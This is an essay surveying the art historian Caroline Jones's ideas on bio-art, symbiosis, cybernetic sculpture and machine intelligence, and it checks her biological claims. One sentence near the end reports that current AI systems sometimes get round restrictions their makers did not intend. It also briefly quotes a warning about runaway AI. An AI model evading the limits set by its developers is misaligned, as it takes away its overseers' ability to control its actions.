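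Jones uses "bio-fiction" for work at the "frankly phantasmagorical edge" of bio-art, which is art made with living materials. Its makers use real organisms and substances to set up situations that visitors have to imagine their way into, without posing as scientists. At a Guggenheim event, Jones asked each speaker what they would splice into themselves from another species. The artist Anicka Yi wanted tentacles, the novelist Jeff VanderMeer wanted a bat's echolocation, and Jones chose a sequoia's sense of time.

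Jones's main example is Yi's 2017 exhibition at the Guggenheim. Yi told visitors that the scent in the air combined carpenter-ant pheromones with the smell of an Asian-American woman in Manhattan. Visitors had already breathed it in by the time they read this, and the squeamish might wonder whether it was doing something to them, which is the question that makes the work a fiction. Sissel Tolaas's walls in *Sensorium* had also exposed visitors to other people's smells, but Yi added another species and a doubt about where the visitor's body stops. Jones noticed that the museum worried about the bacteria Yi had sealed in a case, but nobody worried about the ventilation while workers sprayed toxic paint in the next gallery.

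The other case is the work of the French artist Pierre Huyghe. Jones describes, from photographs, aquariums in which a boulder floats and a hermit crab has moved into a copy of a Brancusi sculpture. This is probably *Zoodram 5* (2011) or a closely related work, since *The Medium Is Leaking* (Rottmann, 2019) lists a resin shell after Brancusi's *Sleeping Muse* among that work's contents. Jones imagines our Brancusis tumbling into the sea one day and hermit crabs finding them very useful. It's a good joke about art history, but the example fits Uexküll's view, because the crab uses the famous head as a house without learning anything about Brancusi.

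### Symbiontics

Jones calls her position "symbiontics", a word that joins "symbiosis" to "ontic", a philosophical term for what exists. It is the idea that living with other species is the basic condition of being, and that the individual is a philosophical abstraction from that condition. She credits the theorist Donna Haraway and the biologist Scott Gilbert with similar concepts, but theirs belong to theories of evolution. Jones says in The Brooklyn Rail that she wants "a widespread change in cultural beliefs".

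Jones begins the argument with the history of the air. Early bacteria evolved to give off oxygen, which poisoned many of the organisms around them and made animals possible. Living things have kept the balance of gases roughly steady ever since. She then turns to a 1959 lecture in which von Foerster attacked the fashionable phrase "self-organizing system". He argued that a closed system would run down because its disorder would increase. An organism can build order only by drawing energy and order from its environment, so he considered the phrase meaningless unless it included the surroundings that the system lives on. Jones extends this to people, who depend on bacteria to digest and on plants to breathe.

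The dependence is real, but a living thing is still an individual. Jones herself adopts the formula that a living thing is "environmentally open and operationally closed", meaning that it takes in food from outside, while its own processes determine what it does with the food. The second half of the formula describes an individual quite well.

A further difficulty is that symbiosis is a fact about life and does not by itself give people a reason to be kind. Jones told Maju (2023), in *Can the recent revolution in BioArt revise human relationship to the planet?*, that people might learn "to replace competition with collaboration". But symbiosis in the biologist's sense includes parasites such as ticks as well as bees on apple blossom, and Jones wrote her 2020 essay during a pandemic, when a virus connected people. She therefore needs a separate argument for reciprocity, which she takes mostly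 from Indigenous thought about what humans owe other beings.

### Fungi, spiders and wall labels

She presented the idea to the public in *Symbionts*, an exhibition she curated at the List with Natalie Bell and Selby Nimrod. It ran from 21 October 2022 to 26 February 2023 and included fourteen artists, among them Yi and Huyghe. According to the MIT List Visual Arts Center's *Symbionts*, bio-art in the 2000s had centred on artists who manipulated genetic code, while the newer artists gave up some control to their materials. In an interview with Sholis in *Together Forever*, Jones instead traced the newer artists' work to systems art, particularly Haacke's grass.

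The descent is easiest to see in Gilberto Esparza's *Autophotosynthetic Plants* (2013–14). Twelve towers of microbial fuel cells filtered local wastewater into a central vessel of plants and fish, and turned the organic waste into electricity that produced flashes of light. The work resembles the Krefeld plant, but uses bacteria to clean the water. Esparza added documentaries about the politics of wastewater in Boston and Mexico City, and in *A truer reciprocity* Harrington reports that she overheard the liveliest conversations of her visits in that room. Yi had put white 3D-printed shapes in a wall-mounted tank of algae, and Harrington saw that the algae had grown into a new composition in the month between her two visits.

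Attendants kept telling Harrington not to touch anything, although the show was about contact. MIT's safety staff also had worries, mainly about fungus, and Jones thought these were justified.

Kitnick (2022), in *Symbionts*, a review for 4Columns, found much of the work impossible to understand without the labels. A visitor can't see that a sculpture contains testosterone or that its glaze is breast milk. This criticism is less damaging to Jones than to most curators, because she had already argued in *Eyesight Alone* that Greenberg couldn't see a Mondrian properly without having read about Mondrian. Kitnick's more serious complaint was that "though there are mushrooms aplenty here, humans are in short supply," at a time when critics had gone back to asking who holds power over whom. He singled out Crystal Z Campbell's works about Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman. Doctors took Lacks's cancer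 cells without her knowledge, and laboratories still grow them. Her cells live on among other organisms, but what matters morally is what particular people did to her, and it is hard to explain why that was wrong using a philosophy that starts by demoting the individual.

ArtReview's *Eco-Artists Imagine a More Symbiotic Future* asked whether the nonhuman "collaborators" were being used as symbols of human ideals. The doubt is fair, since Yi chose the tank and the light that draws the algae upward, and the algae did not agree to take part. Huyghe's piece comes closest to an exception. Harrington, citing the wall text, writes that the gallery released ninety-six cellar spiders into a side room. Most of them seem to have moved to other parts of the building.

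Jones called the exhibition "a modest utopian proposal", something to fold up and put in a pocket, and said that people change "incrementally—then all at once". The reviews show that it started arguments, but it is unknown whether anyone lives differently because of it.

Others have since taken up the connections she drew. A 2024 book by Ursula Ströbele, listed in Paula Cooper Gallery's *Hans Haacke Selected Bibliography*, pairs Haacke with Huyghe as makers of nonhuman living sculpture since the 1960s. Yi described her installation *Message from the Mud* to The Brooklyn Rail (2026) as a "prehistoric biofiction", explaining that biology "also wants a biography to be written". She uses the term more loosely than Jones, to mean something closer to a life story told on behalf of mud. Huyghe's *UUmwelt*, shown on screens in MoMA's sculpture garden from July to November 2026, takes its title from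 Uexküll's term. According to Apollo's *Pierre Huyghe* (2026), he had someone picture a series of images while inside a brain scanner, then used a neural network to guess from the scans what the person had pictured.

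## What she argues about artificial intelligence, 2018 to the present

Jones came to write about AI through John Brockman, who ran the website Edge, which began as an informal New York gathering of intellectuals called the Reality Club and moved online in 1996. Brockman asked 25 people, including Jones, to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular 1950 book on the social dangers of automation. *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collects their essays. Most contributors are scientists or engineers, and many discuss whether people could control machines more capable than themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, warns of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". Jones asks whether the machines are intelligent at all.

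She had already given Edge a short answer at the end of *A Common Sense* in 2018. "This idea of intelligence as something in a box driving a car," Jones said, "that's just not intelligence to me." She described learning as a collective effort to work out "how to be better creatures on earth", and said intelligence depends on people engaging with one another until they reach a common sense. Kant took that shared sense for granted, but Jones thinks people have to build and protect it, and decide which other creatures it includes. Her definition is partly moral, and most people would find it odd that it excludes a brilliant swindler.

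### Machines that reacted

Her essay for Brockman is "The Artistic Use of Cybernetic Beings". Quotations from it here come from a pre-publication manuscript of the whole book, under the working title *Deep Thinking*, so the printed wording may differ. The manuscript is on Epstein Exposed, a website of documents connected with the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

Jones begins with the artists who took up cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s. She argues that they wanted machines that behaved like bodies and had little interest in machines that think, partly because few of them had access to a computer. They could get switches, microphones, electronic eyes and breadboards, which are boards for wiring trial circuits. To them a computer was "an adjunct organ in a kit of parts".

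Jones is wary of the word "cybernetics". Wiener took it from the Greek for a ship's steersman, and she points out that the steersman also commanded the slaves at the oars. The same root gives "governor", James Watt's name for the device that kept a steam engine from running too fast.

The artists' interest peaked in 1968, when the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London held *Cybernetic Serendipity*. One exhibit was Gordon Pask's *Colloquy of Mobiles*, in which "male" rods signalled to "female" fibreglass bulbs. Visitors had to work out what would set the machines off, and Jones says this made each visitor a biological component of the system, or a cyborg.

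The same year, Wen-Ying Tsai showed his "Cybernetic Sculpture" in New York. A base vibrated thin steel rods 30 times a second under strobe lights, and the flash rate changed when someone clapped or came close. If the strobe also flashes 30 times a second, it lights each rod at the same point in its swing, and the rod seems to stand still. At 29 flashes a second, each flash lights the rod slightly further through its swing, so the rod appears to sway about once a second. Visitors saw something like an underwater plant responding to them, though the rods were vibrating steadily throughout.

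Her best example is *Senster* (1970), by Edward Ihnatowicz, a Polish émigré who was unsure whether he was an artist. It was a hydraulic machine about 4.5 metres long, with joints modelled on a lobster's claw. Jones explains in a separate French essay, also titled *Senster*, that the machine had no button or lever. It was fixed in place, with channels for sound and detectors for movement, and a very limited 12-bit computer controlled its movement. When people spoke softly and moved gently, it came towards them. When they shouted or gestured suddenly, it pulled back, because Ihnatowicz had programmed it to seem shy. The first time he ran the program, he cleared his throat, and the machine turned to him in what looked like concern.

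Jones calls this behaviour rather than "intelligence" because the machine's appeal did not depend on knowledge. It imitated an animal's instincts and stirred feelings in the people who watched it. The feedback also ran both ways. The visitor's voice moved the machine, and in Jones's account the visitor was the one who learned, because the machine's retreat taught the visitor to be quiet.

She also calls *Senster* an early case of "emergent behavior", which is only partly right, because Ihnatowicz wrote the recoil into the program. He could not specify in advance how a particular visitor and the machine would adjust to each other.

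### From simulated life to "intelligence"

Jones criticizes these 1960s environments as "uncritical, largely masculine" and jokes about the "creaky gender theater" of Pask's machines. Her French essay credits the theatre designer Yolanda Sonnabend with making his fibreglass forms, much as *Machine in the Studio* had credited Warhol's assistants.

Jones prefers the women artists who followed in the 1990s. Lynn Hershman Leeson's interactive dolls, *CyberRoberta* and *Tillie, the Telerobotic Doll*, made visitors aware that they were staring. Jones connects the dolls with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though by Jones's own dates Hershman Leeson began the series in 1995, the year before Dolly was born. Judith Barry's *Imagination, Dead Imagine* (1991) projected an androgynous head onto a cube of ten-foot screens while fluids, powders and insects ran down its face. Although the head was only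 a signal, it was shown suffering as a body would. Jones takes the work to mean that intelligence detached from a body is "no intelligence at all".

In the 1955 proposal that probably first used the term "artificial intelligence", John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Jones calls this a "modest theoretical goal" that has since grown into Google DeepMind's ambition to "Solve intelligence". But the 1955 goal was hardly modest, since it covered every feature of intelligence. The change that matters to her argument is from simulating intelligence to claiming to have it.

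She then makes an economic complaint: "What we hear cracking is not code but small-scale capitalism". She lists drivers' jobs, direct marketing, entertainment and health care. She offers no evidence, and in 2019 taxi drivers had lost fares mainly to Uber's human drivers. But few of the other contributors to Brockman's book raised the subject. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, Selinger (2019) found more thoughtful analyses of AI outside the book and regretted its neglect of political economy, but picked out Jones's chapter as interesting.

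The last artwork in the essay is a 2014 installation by the French artist Philippe Parreno, which Jones calls the "firefly piece" because its full title is so long. It shows flickering drawings of fireflies beside green binary figures. Parreno animated both with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game uses a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Some patterns move across the grid, and some make copies of themselves. The Epstein Exposed manuscript gets one rule wrong, stating that a live cell with three live neighbours dies of crowding. Under that rule, a square of four live cells, which lasts forever in Conway's game, would vanish at once.

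Jones questions the claim, made by the narrator of a Stephen Hawking film, that Conway's cells can reproduce "just as life does in the real world". Nobody watching Parreno's fireflies thinks they are alive, and she wants people to be as sceptical about machine intelligence. She argues that a model is only part of a signalling system, and that it amounts to intelligence when living creatures use it to make meaning. She bases this on Bateson's view that mind extends outside the skin, and ends by calling for a return to left cybernetics.

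Jones's comparison of intelligence to life is weaker than she thinks. A computer simulation of rain doesn't make anything wet, but a computer simulation of someone adding up a bill gives the right total. Simulated life may likewise not be alive, but at least some of what people call intelligence is like addition, in that simulating it gives the same result as doing it.

### The immune system as a learner

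Edge followed the book with a conference in Morris, Connecticut. There, in *Questioning the Cranial Paradigm*, Jones (2019) argued against the assumption that intelligence is located in the brain and proposed the immune system as a better model. The immune system is spread through the body, and it learns and remembers, as far as anyone knows, without consciousness.

The body makes immune cells with a huge variety of receptors, largely at random. When a receptor happens to fit part of an invading microbe, the cell carrying it multiplies. Some of its descendants survive for years, and this larger stock of matching cells is the body's memory of the infection. Jones is more interested in how the immune system learns what to leave alone. Food is foreign matter, but the body learns to tolerate it when it is eaten. She says the same food in the lungs might set off a violent asthmatic attack.

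Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, suggested that one kind of intelligence breaks a problem into steps and another builds an accurate account of the outside world. Jones objected to the second. She complained of "representation fetishists", who think that intelligence requires an inner model, and grouped them with the "neuron supremacists". She said an immune cell has no map of the body and "needs to know where it needs to go". This is plausible, since a cell can follow a chemical trail to a wound. But the immune cells that remain after measles carry a record of the virus, which looks a lot like a representation of something outside them, so the immune system probably does need representations of some kind.

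The physicist Stephen Wolfram asked what immunologists' overall model of the immune system was, and why antibody production does not grow out of control. "I'm not going to be able to answer that," Jones said, but anyone who wants to model AI on the immune system would need the answer.

Robert Axelrod, who studies how cooperation evolves, asked Jones whether hormones were another form of intelligence. "Oh, absolutely," she replied. He questioned her claim that the immune system's goals "shift every day", saying that its methods change but its goal of protecting the host is stable. Jones granted that this sounded reasonable, then asked why evolution had not eliminated cancer. Axelrod's argument is stronger. Most cancers occur after people have had their children, when natural selection has little effect, and a system can fail at a goal without the goal having changed.

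The novelist Ian McEwan made the same difficulty clearer by bringing up Crohn's disease and arthritis, in which the body attacks itself. Jones described treatments that might retrain it. "But the system can make mistakes," McEwan said, and she agreed. Calling something a mistake, though, assumes that the system had a goal and failed to meet it.

The exchange with the philosopher of mind David Chalmers is the most useful for understanding her view of machines. He said that his smartphone was "totally self", because he trusts its maps and phone numbers as he trusts his own memory. Jones asked if he never got spam calls. Chalmers answered that spam falls outside the self because he doesn't trust it, and she accepted the phone as "a prosthetic self". So she allows that a machine can be part of an intelligent system, but objects to the claim that it is intelligent on its own.

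The historian Peter Galison, her co-editor on *Picturing Science, Producing Art*, asked how the artists were using such ideas. Jones described a Parreno installation in Berlin where bacteria, linked with AI and other computing, turned the lights on and off and raised the blinds as people moved about. She compared the visitors to invaders and the gallery to an immune system responding to them. Presumably the bacteria supplied the signals and electric motors raised the blinds. The installation fits her argument better than Parreno's fireflies do, because it joined living things and computers in one circuit.

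Jones wanted the meeting to "reboot AI" on the ecological approach of James Gibson, an American psychologist. Gibson held that people perceive by picking up information from their surroundings as they move, without having to assemble a picture in the head first. As someone walks towards a doorway, it expands in their view, and the rate of expansion indicates how soon they will reach it, so they can slow down in time without calculating distance or speed. Jones did not say how an engineer should apply this. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist in her audience, had already tried something similar at MIT in the 1980s with insect-like robots that walked without an internal map. At the conference he supported her with the example of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, yet 20 of them form a separate network in its gut.

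### Checking the biology

Jones called her talk a "provocation" and said she was not a scientist. But several of her facts are wrong, and the errors affect her argument in different ways.

Jones is mistaken that bacteria outweigh the body's own cells, and she probably confused weight with number. Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated in 2016 that a 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells. The mistake doesn't affect her point that people depend on bacteria.

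Jones is only partly right about glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. At a neuroscience "boot camp" at Penn, someone told her that glia were unimportant, just the house-cleaning staff. "I'm a feminist," she answered. "The house cleaning staff is important to me." She was right that they matter. Experiments published in 2025 found that noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness, changes the activity of neurons partly by acting first on glia called astrocytes. But she describes glia as "entirely involved in the immune system", which is true only of the type called microglia. Others insulate nerve fibres or regulate the chemistry around neurons. She also thought that common antidepressants depend on glia to reabsorb serotonin, but the neurons that release serotonin do most of the reabsorbing.

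She told the conference, incorrectly, that scientists had neglected immune tolerance. Three researchers shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine for explaining how the body restrains immune cells that would attack it, and they did the main work between 1995 and 2003. The prize does support her view that tolerance is important. She was too hopeful about treating autoimmune disease by feeding patients the protein under attack. This works in mice, but large human trials for multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis were disappointing.

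Her worst error was to say that polio vaccine comes in "a witch's brew of cholera and diseased bacteria", by which she meant adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response. The standard injected polio vaccine contains killed virus and no adjuvant, and the usual adjuvant in other vaccines is an aluminium salt. She may have been thinking of the bacterial adjuvants that researchers give to laboratory animals.

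She also passed on the idea that pollutants act as adjuvants and are causing more autoimmune disease. Wolfram thought this would be fairly easy to test. Jones replied that Monsanto did not want the research done, and that it was hard to find unexposed people for comparison. The shortage of unexposed people is a real obstacle to a study, but neither reason is evidence for the idea.

### A definition and a dated claim

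Separately from her definition of intelligence, Jones writes in her essay that cybernetic artists worked with "the emergent behaviors of life that elude AI in its current condition". This claim about AI describes what machines could do around 2019, so it can go out of date.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did not attend the conference, objected to statements of this kind in a written contribution to Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*. He writes that AI is moving so fast that present-tense remarks about it "are dated almost before they are uttered". He adds that saying AI doesn't know what it is talking about is trivial as a remark about the present and "undefended" as a claim about the next thirty years. Because Jones limits her statement to AI "in its current condition", the charge of triviality applies to it, but the objection about the next thirty years does not.

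As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They also sometimes get round restrictions in ways their makers neither programmed nor wanted. If "emergent" behaviour means behaviour that nobody wrote into the program, AI now shows a great deal of it. These systems still don't feed themselves, heal or grow, so the claim holds if the important word is "life", but it then means little more than that computers are not organisms.

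Her definition is harder to refute, because no test score is evidence for or against it. In "In Praise of Wetware", a 2019 commentary excerpted in MIT News' *Ethics, computing, and AI*, she describes human cognition as "wet" and distributed, and says it "may not even be bounded by our own skin". She recommends understanding this wetware, and its dependence on a larger ecosystem, before claiming to have produced intelligence in machines.

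That is reasonable advice about what to claim but poor advice about what can be built, since engineers have made very capable systems without understanding the brain or the gut. An undated notice from the Michael Dukakis Institute, announcing that she had joined a board on the history of AI, quotes a stronger version: "Humans must truly understand intelligence to re-create it." This is probably false, because intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it.

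Jones's definition of intelligence also contains a tension. She calls the immune system intelligent because it learns, remembers and adapts without being conscious, but machine-learning systems do all of that too. To avoid calling them intelligent, she has to rely on the other part of her view, that intelligence belongs to living things that depend on one another. She never fully explains why intelligence should require that dependence.

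### After 2019

In April 2021 Jones helped convene *Unfolding Intelligence*, a week-long online symposium at MIT, and according to MIT she ran its "Open Systems" panel. Her guests included Jenna Sutela, an artist who works with neural networks and bacteria, and the biologist Megan Frederickson, who was trying to evolve root bacteria into better partners for legumes. Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media theorist, argued that AI engineers overlook trust, care and community, and that Indigenous ideas of relationship could change how they work.

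Jones's own remarks were more open to machine intelligence than before. In Arts at MIT's *Unfolding Intelligence* (2021), she says she wants to extend intelligence to forms that might be "machinically more than human", as well as to other species. This is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, since it comes from her description of a panel she convened, but in 2018 she had refused to call a self-driving car intelligent. The following year she told Sholis that "words associated with life should remain the purview of the living". She was talking about companies that speak of "harvesting" hogs, and did not say whether "intelligence" was one of those words.

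Penguin lists Jones as a contributor to *Agnieszka Kurant Collective Intelligence* (2024), a book about an artist who researches collective intelligence. She does not appear to have published a position on regulating AI or on the catastrophic risks that worried Tallinn. In her essay, she criticises automated weapons and the treatment of workers, which she blames on "right cybernetics", but she proposes no law or policy for either.
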